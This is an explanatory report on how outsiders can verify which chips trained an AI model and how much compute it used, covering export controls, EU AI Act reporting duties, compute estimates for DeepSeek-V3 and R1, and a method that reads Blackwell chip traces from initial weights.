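# Verifying which hardware and how much compute trained an AI model

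## What has to be shown about a training run

Training provenance covers which chips trained an AI model, how much computation they did, and what data and procedure were used. The developer knows these facts, but everyone else depends on what it chooses to publish, and a developer that used forbidden chips or exceeded a legal limit on computation has a reason to publish false information. Researchers in machine learning, cryptography and AI policy have proposed many ways for outsiders to check developers' statements, but few are ready for use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed these methods and judged that the vast majority needed years of research and development first.

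### Why anyone asks

The most pressing reason is export control. In 2022 the United States began to block sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. US rules allow sales there of some Hopper chips made by Nvidia, the leading maker, but bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell. On 12 November 2026, a nonprofit research group called Unemployment Labs reported Blackwell patterns in the numbers that make up six recent Chinese models (Mahadik, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, 2026). That did not show that anyone had broken the law, because Chinese firms can rent Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia. Four days later the US Commerce Department released a rule aimed at the rental market. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount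 of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train models on such a company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). To enforce it, officials have to know whose model a given group of chips was working on.

Some laws also depend on how much computation a training run used. Scher and Thiergart name the EU AI Act and a US executive order of 2023 as policies that treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk. A US rule of January 2025 went further and required licences to export models whose developers keep the weights private and whose training took 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025). The Commerce Department never enforced the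 rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

International agreements are a more distant reason. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem to nuclear inspection, since the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models, just as the same centrifuges can produce uranium for reactors or bombs. No treaty limits training today. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive governance.

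### What happens in a training run

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights determine what the model produces from a given input, and training is the process that sets them.

A training run begins with initialisation, when software fills the file of weights with pseudo-random values. An algorithm computes these random-looking values from a short starting number, the seed, so the same seed on the same kind of machine gives the same values. Training then proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips take a batch of training data (for a language model, passages of text), run it through the model, measure how far off the predictions were, and work out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. They make all those changes at once and go on to the next batch. A run repeats this thousands or millions of times. The numbers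 in the file after the last step are the model.

Each step consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. A big model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so the developer splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and puts one on each chip. The chips must exchange results constantly, which is why large runs need thousands of specialised chips with fast links between them, working for weeks or months.

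During training, the developer periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that can each take up terabytes. A saved record of the checkpoints, the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds is called a training transcript, and someone else could in principle use it to repeat the run.

In principle, a verifier could check a training run by repeating it. In practice, two repetitions of the same run drift apart because of tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic, as Shavit notes. Repeating a whole run also takes as much compute as the original, which is prohibitive.

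### Model M

In a hypothetical case, a developer based in a country that may not buy Blackwell chips wants to sell a model, M, abroad. It declares that M's training took 2×10^25 operations on 8,000 Hopper-class chips over 90 days. The government of an importing country suspects that the developer used Blackwell chips. So far, that government has only M's weights file and the developer's declaration.

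The declared figures are arithmetically plausible. Shavit puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, at 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 8,000 chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) could do 6.2×10^25 operations. The developer claims about a third of that. Real runs fall well short of top speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so nothing is obviously wrong. But a developer could easily make up figures that pass this check.

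In the literature, the developer is the prover, which makes a claim about a training run, and the importing state is the verifier, which checks it. How hard the claim is to check depends on what kind of cheater the prover might be. Shavit borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who may gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if they can still appear compliant.

Against a covert adversary, the verifier needs only a good chance of detecting cheating, and Shavit's calculations aim to catch a forbidden run with 90 per cent probability. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would, so open refusal is not a problem. But the adversary can be a government with professional hackers, and Shavit allows for one that uses more compute to fake the evidence than the forbidden run took. Spoofing means producing evidence that passes a check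 although the claim is false.

Some evidence suggests that officials already think in these terms. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* relays a Reuters report in which a senior Trump administration official alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and was expected to remove the technical traces before release.

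The assumption fits M because M's developer wants access to a foreign market. It fits less well when a developer publishes its weights online for anyone to download and needs nobody's permission. Such a developer may still care about its reputation or chip supply, but it can ignore the verifier's requests with little consequence, leaving the verifier with only what it can learn from the published file.

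### Three claims in one declaration

The sentence about M contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

One claim to verify is that Hopper-class chips trained M. The claim has to specify which part of the training it covers. The patterns that Unemployment Labs found date from initialisation, before the first training step. The group wrote that the patterns support, "without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). A model can also have more than one kind of chip in its past, so naming a single kind may not be a complete answer. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the researchers found that Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is built on weights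 from the Hopper era and contains a small part that matches Blackwell.

The compute claim is that training took 2×10^25 operations, and checking it depends on where the count begins. Shavit describes an easy way to cheat, in which the prover reports one long run as several short ones, each under the limit and "initialised" with the weights that the previous run ended on. His remedy is to require that each run start from the output of a known pseudo-random generator with a short seed, so that the verifier can confirm that the starting weights were fresh. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that addresses the same problem. A security processor attached to each chip would count the operations behind every intermediate result and pass the count along with the result. A verifier could then trace the counts from the finished weights back to the random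 start and add them up.

A developer can show that M took at least 2×10^25 operations by producing records of that much work. But laws usually concern the upper bound on compute, and records of work done cannot establish that there was no further work.

The completeness claim is that no undeclared chips or computation contributed to M. The developer does not have to make this claim explicitly. An importing state that reads "8,000 Hopper-class chips" will take it to mean *only* those chips, and its suspicion will be that the developer also used others.

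### Why "nothing else" is the hardest to show

Even if the developer proves that 8,000 Hopper chips worked on M for 90 days, it may also have used Blackwell chips for a further month, and no amount of evidence about the Hopper chips can rule that out. Shavit similarly points out that companies could publish verified transcripts of their large runs without proving that they hadn't also trained other models in secret.

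A verifier can rule out a violation if it knows every chip the prover has and what each one was doing at all times. Shavit's monitoring system uses this approach, with chips logging traces of their own activity. In a version that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks that the register is correct, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have taken place. The same approach can be applied to training data. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the simplest way to show that a forbidden text was not used is to show that all the data came from known, audited collections. *Training Witnesses* (2026) offers a less demanding statistical method that can give formal guarantees that a piece of data was absent from training, but these guarantees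 cover only the training process being examined, not a second one run elsewhere.

The rule determines how complete the list has to be. If those 8,000 chips were the only hardware that ever worked on M, M cannot have reached 10^26 operations in 90 days, because the chips could have done at most 6.2×10^25 at full speed. That limit would be higher if the developer used lower-precision arithmetic, which chips do faster. The verifier would not need to know how efficiently the chips ran. A threshold rule can therefore tolerate some inaccuracy in the records.

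When a rule bans a type of chip, such as Blackwell, even a small amount of unexplained compute leaves open whether any of those chips took part. That amount could be large. At full speed, the 8,000 declared chips would finish M's declared compute in about 29 of the 90 days. A verifier who cannot tell whether chips were waiting or working must allow that they may have spent the other 61 days' worth of capacity on something else. The verifier would also have to look for undeclared chips.

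Those outside chips are the worst part of the problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, that many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at training one model across scattered sites, so several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. A verifier who watches only the big data centres would miss such a run.

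### Evidence about which file?

Evidence about a training run is useful to the importing state only if it links the run to the particular weights file at the border. A developer could hand over flawless records of a 90-day run on 8,000 Hopper chips, but if that run produced some other model, the records would be irrelevant to M.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign statements about a run, including the type of chip and the software versions, and attach them to the fingerprint of the finished model. A buyer can then compute the fingerprint of the file it received and check whether the statements apply to it. This prevents the developer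 from moving the statements to another model or substituting a different model under the same name.

The fingerprint identifies which file the statements are about, but it doesn't make them true. With ordinary software, an independent party can often check further by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing fingerprints. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this fails for trained models because training again does not produce an identical file. There is therefore no correct fingerprint to compare with, and people have to trust whoever vouches for the file. Some stages after training, such as rounding the weights to make the file smaller, do give the same result every time. If M's developer sells a rounded version, the importing state could confirm that it came from the original weights if it were allowed to repeat the rounding on them.

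A fingerprint is more useful when the developer hands it over early, as a commitment. The prover gives the verifier the hash of a file, keeps the file private, and reveals it later, when the verifier can check that it hasn't changed. M's developer could commit to its data order, settings and seed on day 0 and to the finished weights on day 90. According to Shavit, the timing matters because nobody knows at the start of a run what weights it will produce, so the prover cannot tailor a false recipe to fit them. He concedes that the method does not extend easily to training in which the model generates its own data as it goes, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, because there is no fixed data to commit to beforehand.

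Commitments also let a prover answer questions about files without showing them. In ZkAudit, one of the schemes that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, a developer commits to its training data and weights and supplies a mathematical proof that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for other facts about the committed files.

For M, such a scheme would tie the weights to the data and the training procedure. It would also support most of the compute claim, since anyone who knows the procedure can work out how many operations it takes. But it would not establish the chip claim, because the developer could commit to everything on day 0, follow the recipe exactly, and still run it on Blackwell chips.

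## What developers declare and how outsiders check the figures

Most of what outsiders know about training runs comes from developers' own statements, such as a paragraph in a technical report or a form sent to a regulator. The importing state has one such statement about M. It can compare the figures in the statement with one another and with the weights file, but first it needs to know how people count training compute.

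### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should apply the EU AI Act, describe two methods. One starts from the model. For a typical language model, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Working backwards to find out how to change each weight costs about twice as much, or four operations. That makes six.

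The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed the chips reached. Developers can measure U, but outsiders usually have to guess it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. It prefers to count from the model when it can, to avoid guessing U.

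Estimating training compute from a model's weights requires an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Epoch AI counts only the weights active for a given token.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually detailed account of the training. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting from the model gives

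6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Anyone who forgot about the experts and used all 671 billion weights would get 6×10^25, which is 18 times too high.

For the hardware count, DeepSeek declared 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the Hopper-generation H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 9.89×10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the declared hours would yield 9.9×10^24 operations, so the two methods agree only if utilisation was about a third.

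That is a normal figure, so the declaration looks sound. But DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The peak speed also depends on the version of the chip. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumed the plug-in card version (PCIe) and found a utilisation of around 23 per cent for the main run. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper, the company's engineers describe servers built with the faster SXM version. The same declaration then implies quite different utilisations:

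| Peak speed assumed (operations per second) | Ceiling for the declared hours | Utilisation needed for 3.3×10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, SXM: 9.9×10^14 | 9.9×10^24 | 33% |
| 8-bit, PCIe: 1.5×10^15 | 1.5×10^25 | 22% |
| 8-bit, SXM: 2.0×10^15 | 2.0×10^25 | 17% |

Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main training of models on H800s, so all three results are believable. But if DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as many tokens and declared the same hours, the required utilisation would double, and on the bottom row it would be 33 per cent, still within that range. The agreement between the two methods therefore rules out a gross lie about the hours or the tokens, but not a lie by a factor of two.

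An outsider can narrow the gap somewhat by asking why utilisation was low, as Epoch AI did for V3. Because DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, the chips had to send intermediate results to one another for nearly every token. Epoch AI estimated that one part of this traffic, sent over the slower network between servers, would have taken more than 11 days of a run that lasted about 55. The run also needed several other transfers of similar size. DeepSeek sent data while the chips were computing and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips, but Epoch AI still found the low utilisation unsurprising and concluded that there was no evidence of underreporting.

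V3's design also fits the chips that DeepSeek named. The H800's links within a server run at 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company responded by sorting the 256 experts into eight groups, each on its own server, and letting each token use experts from at most four groups. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less need to do this. But the match is weak evidence, because a developer could train the same design on better hardware.

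### The number nobody can read off the file

The importing state can check P itself if it has M's weights file. Epoch AI did the equivalent for V3 by multiplying the dimensions in its published configuration file, and confirmed that the experts hold about 653 billion weights. D is harder to check, because a model's size is little indication of how much text it was trained on.

Worked examples from the European Commission show that a model's number of weights is only loosely related to its training compute. One anonymous model has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5×10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million weights but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 operations, nearly twice as many. Even the size of the dataset would not determine D, the number of tokens processed in training, because developers can go through the same data many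 times. A third model in the Commission's list went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion.

If M has 200 billion active weights, the declared 2×10^25 operations correspond to about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can declare that token count and the state can check the multiplication, but the state needs records of the run to learn whether it stopped at 17 trillion tokens.

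### What belongs in the total

Two honest developers could also report different totals for the same model because they counted different parts of the work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer checking whether it has crossed the threshold for the strictest duties must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text produced by a model, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it starts from an earlier model's weights, it must add the compute used to train them, so splitting one long run into several short ones doesn't lower the total.

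Developers are also allowed to leave out testing, exploratory experiments, failed attempts at synthetic data and the training of reward models, which score the main model's answers. They can even omit the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A developer could therefore use 10^26 operations to train a parent, distil it into a product using 10^24, and correctly declare about 10^24 for the product, plus the operations used to generate the training outputs.

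The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from outside. The model produces many answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1. To estimate the compute used in the first phase, Epoch AI started from about 8,000 steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens, both read from DeepSeek's charts. It took the number of questions per step (1,024) and answers per question (64) from DeepSeek's earlier work, because the company had not stated them for R1. Together these figures give about 2 trillion tokens. V3's method of attending to earlier text takes a lot of compute when it generates answers, so Epoch AI allowed 8 operations per active weight per token instead of 6. The resulting estimate was 6.1×10^23 operations, a little under a fifth of the compute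 that went into V3. Epoch AI warned that the figure would halve if DeepSeek had used 512 questions per step.

DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI had assumed, that pays for 147,000 chip-hours. Even at 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak in Epoch AI's calculation, which is generous for reinforcement learning, the chips would perform about 1.6×10^23 operations in that time, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI may have guessed the number of questions or answers too high, or the stated cost may leave out some of the work, and it isn't possible to tell which from the cost alone. A careful outsider's estimate can therefore be about four times what a developer's stated cost implies, even when the developer has published its method.

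Developers also use compute for experiments before the final run. DeepSeek's engineers tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights before they used it for V3. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 technical innovations behind V3 and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the compute used to develop each, and found that the requirements of the compute-intensive ones double every year. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

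The same gap explains much of the public argument over DeepSeek. Epoch AI priced V3's main run at about $5.3 million, while SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both can be true, since the first is the rental price of one run and the second is the purchase price of a fleet. The fleet matters more to a verifier concerned about undeclared compute. DeepSeek declared 2,048 chips for V3, but SemiAnalysis noted job advertisements claiming access to tens of thousands.

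### How wide the outside estimates are

When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the developer's model would have needed to reach its score. It combines these estimates with anything known about the developer's hardware.

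The method assumes that a developer that doesn't disclose its compute was about as efficient as the others, and this assumption can fail, as it did with V3. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as V3 and scores significantly worse. Estimating V3's compute from its scores and Llama's record would therefore have given a figure that was far too high, which is one reason people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency, but the method still can't distinguish a secret technical improvement from secret compute.

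Epoch AI labels each estimate with a confidence level that stands for a 90 per cent range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. For an estimate of 2×10^25, M's declared figure, the ranges would be:

| Label | 90% range around 2×10^25 |
|---|---|
| Confident | 7×10^24 to 6×10^25 |
| Likely | 2×10^24 to 2×10^26 |
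| Speculative | 6×10^23 to 6×10^26 |

Even the narrowest range extends both above and below 10^25, the main EU threshold, so an estimate of this kind could justify questions to a developer but hardly a penalty. The labels reflect how much Epoch AI had to assume, not whether the developer told the truth. If a developer reports its compute directly, Epoch AI labels the figure "confident". Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because OpenAI disclosed little and the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration. The outside estimates are therefore most precise when the developer has supplied the inputs, which a dishonest developer could falsify.

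### What developers disclose about their chips

Neither formula identifies the type of chip, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose. In 2026, researchers at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies measured how often developers disclose it, using the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*). Software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked research paper. A strong sign, such as a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough to identify the type of chip, while a language model judged weaker signs.

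Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581 (41 per cent) showed signs of Nvidia chips and more than 40 per cent had no recoverable sign of any chip, leaving less than a fifth for all other makers. Disclosure is no better among closed models, whose weights are private. Epoch AI records the training hardware for only 38 per cent of them, and some of those records come from outside reports. Ríos and colleagues say that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which chips trained which model.

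The audit measures disclosure, so its figures are weaker evidence of which hardware developers used. Code that calls CUDA shows that somebody expected to run the model on Nvidia chips, but not that the model was trained on them. The method also identifies a chip's maker better than its generation. The Nvidia product names on the search list run from the P100 to the H200 and include none of the Blackwell data-centre chips, so the importing state could not have used the audit to answer its question about M.

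Some developers volunteer that they trained a model without American chips. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) wrote in a job advertisement that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image "entirely on domestic chips". Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found the advertisement while surveying the hiring pages of six Chinese companies for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Their best guess was that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones, and that small models like GLM-Image are among the exceptions. GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest models. The claim is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its larger models the same way.

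This is still only the company's word, and it's unclear whether "entirely" covers any earlier weights or synthetic data that went into the model. Developers also don't always disclose chips that they seem to have every reason to advertise, so a chip's absence from a developer's documentation is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. Ríos and colleagues found Huawei's Ascend chips in the training documentation of only one notable developer, Zhipu. News outlets have widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Ascend too, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its model descriptions or technical reports.

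### What EU law makes developers report

EU law makes some of these voluntary statements mandatory, depending on how much compute was used to train the model. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law treats a model as posing systemic risk and imposes further duties. V3, at 3.3×10^24, falls between the two thresholds, and M is above both. California's legislature set a higher threshold of 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and by extrapolating the trend, it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

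Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of the training process and provide it when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include at least the training time and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of operations. It does not explicitly mention the type of chip. Developers don't have to publish the documentation.

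The European Commission accepts either counting method, as long as the estimate is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. Developers also have to record their assumptions. The margin is sensible, since some estimates have to be made before the run ends, but a developer that reports 8×10^24 operations could have used 1.04×10^25, above the threshold, and still be within the margin. The Commission also tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic cannot lower a declared total.

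The Act's exemption for openly released models leaves a more awkward gap. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence and makes no money from the model is exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. For most such models, the exemption depends on whether training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer works out that figure itself, and if it puts the model below the threshold, it no longer has to keep the documents that would let anyone check. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first need some reason to suspect the figure.

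The guidelines list four powers over developers, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, demand measures up to recalling the model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The list does not include visiting data centres. Evaluating a model shows what it can do, but capability is a poor guide to training compute, as V3 shows. For the compute figures, the Commission relies mainly on asking developers. It plans to ask less of companies that sign its voluntary code of practice and has warned that others may face more requests.

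### What a declaration is worth

Under Article 101 of the Act, a company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A declaration is therefore more credible than a line in a job advertisement, partly because of the fine and partly because a company that must sign a figure has to involve people, such as lawyers and engineers, who may refuse to go along with a lie. Denain and Wu's study relied on the same effect when it took its figures for Z.ai and MiniMax from the documents the two companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They call these documents their best source so far, but Z.ai's figure covered the computing services it bought from other companies and left out the hardware it owned.

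How much a penalty deters depends on the chance of getting caught. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught declaring a false compute figure, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover has an expected cost of 0.15 per cent of turnover. Hiding forbidden chips or avoiding the duties for systemic-risk models could easily be worth more than that. The chance may be even lower for a number like D, which leaves no obvious mark on the finished file. Legal liability works best alongside other evidence, such as a cloud provider's invoices or a whistleblower's account.

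A specific declaration helps here because later evidence can contradict it. DeepSeek named a chip, a number of chips, a number of tokens and a speed of 3.7 days per trillion tokens. These figures are consistent, since 14.8 trillion tokens at that speed take about 55 days. If an invoice or a former employee had later pointed to a cluster of a different size, that would have conflicted with several of the figures. M's developer has given only three figures and no token count. The importing state should ask for the rest, because each further detail gives a dishonest developer another number to keep consistent with the others, while an honest one loses only some secrecy.

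The verifier's position is much weaker when the developer is outside its jurisdiction. The EU Act tries to address this by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative whom regulators can contact. However, the exemption for openly released models also covers this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk, so regulators may have no EU contact for the foreign developers the Commission would find hardest to fine.

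M's developer wants access to the market, so it has a reason to answer questions, but not necessarily truthfully, because the prosecutors who could punish a false answer work for a different government. If that government wants its companies to hide their use of Blackwell chips, it may even help prepare the answers. For the importing state, a declaration from such a developer mostly establishes what the developer claims. To check that claim, the state has to start with the one piece of evidence it already holds, the weights file, and look for marks that the hardware left in it.

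## Traces of the hardware in the published weights

The file that M's developer hands over contains the numbers that training produced, and may also contain a few of the random numbers that filled it before training began. The positions of these random numbers can depend on the type of chip that generated them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, used this dependence in the report of 12 November 2026 that linked six Chinese models to Blackwell chips. He needed no help from the developers because they had already published the weights.

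### How a chip leaves its mark

Many developers build their models with the software framework PyTorch. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch generates a model's starting values with a random number generator called Philox, which computes each number from the seed and the number's position in a sequence. Philox can compute the millionth number without computing the ones before it, so PyTorch can divide the work among many parallel threads, each with its own sequence.

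The number of workers depends on the chip. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each unit runs 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using …*.

DePue explains the consequence with an example, which Kasanmascheff relays in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers take turns filling positions, worker 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If only 40 workers share the job, worker 1 produces the same sequence of numbers but puts them at positions 1, 41 and 81. The first 40 positions are the same either way, because they hold the first numbers from workers 1 to 40. Position 41 is the first to differ, since it holds worker 1's second number when there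 are 40 workers and worker 41's first number when there are 48.

Applied to real chips, the same rule gives these layouts:

| Chips | Units | Workers | Position of worker 1's second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| Blackwell B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| Blackwell GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

With the same seed, all of these chips therefore generate the same first 270,336 numbers in any block of weights. A smaller block carries no information about the chip, but large models have many larger blocks.

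Training then adjusts the weights, and most of the starting values disappear. The starting values are best preserved in the table that holds a row of numbers for each token. Developers usually leave spare rows for tokens they may add later, and training doesn't adjust a row for a token that never appears in the data. Some training set-ups shrink every weight slightly at each step, including those in unused rows, but each row shrinks by a single factor, which leaves its pattern intact. Weights that training did adjust can also keep a faint resemblance to their starting values, detectable only in the statistics of many weights together.

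### Working backwards from the file

DePue didn't know which seed or layout the developers had used, so he tried about six trillion combinations and compared the numbers each would produce with those in the files. If each chip fills only its own shard, anyone running such a search also has to guess how the developers split the model into shards.

A search that large will produce some matches by chance. DePue measured each match in standard deviations (sigma) above random variation, and his statistical model put the strongest accidental match near 8 sigma. In a normal distribution, a result that extreme occurs less than once in 10^15 tries, so even six trillion tries would probably not produce one. According to Kasanmascheff, the strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. DePue also tested the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search, which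 rules out luck but not other hardware that produces the same layout.

In the most convincing test, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch with the recovered seed on physical chips. He started with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on Hopper chips. The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving starting values, but a Blackwell B300 did not. Those values are equivalent to eight complete rows, since V3 stores 7,168 numbers per token.

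The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, were reversed. The B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows were highly correlated with the chip's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of the preserved rows. DeepSeek used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so a difference in seed can't explain why each model matched only one of the chips. When DePue changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared.

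He also rented a GB200 to test Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, and it reproduced all 13 of the preserved rows he tried. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes this result as a very high correlation, which is weaker than the bit-for-bit match for V4-Flash. For the other four models, the evidence comes from the search alone:

| Model | Developer | Nvidia chips that fit | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
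|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows exact |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 13 of 13 rows matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None |

The method doesn't flag every recent Chinese model. Mahadik reports that models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper, as did earlier models from the four developers in the table. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and its result matched the disclosure every time.

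Little independent checking had been done by mid-November. According to Soha, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but did not name them. Soha also relays a 14 November analysis which found that the public code repository lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Accounts of the code's availability conflict, since Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. DePue published the report himself, without journal review. The Vanguard found no comment from any of the companies named.

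Anyone with the V4-Flash file, the recovered seed and access to a B300 could check much of the claim about V4-Flash in an afternoon, whereas outsiders can't test an anonymous official's allegation.

### From starting values to a training run

Initialisation takes up very little of a training run. A developer can generate the starting values on one machine, copy them to another cluster and train there, and any trace would still point to the first machine. A match therefore shows only that at least one chip with the given layout generated the surviving numbers. The trace also wouldn't show whether a run moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips after a week.

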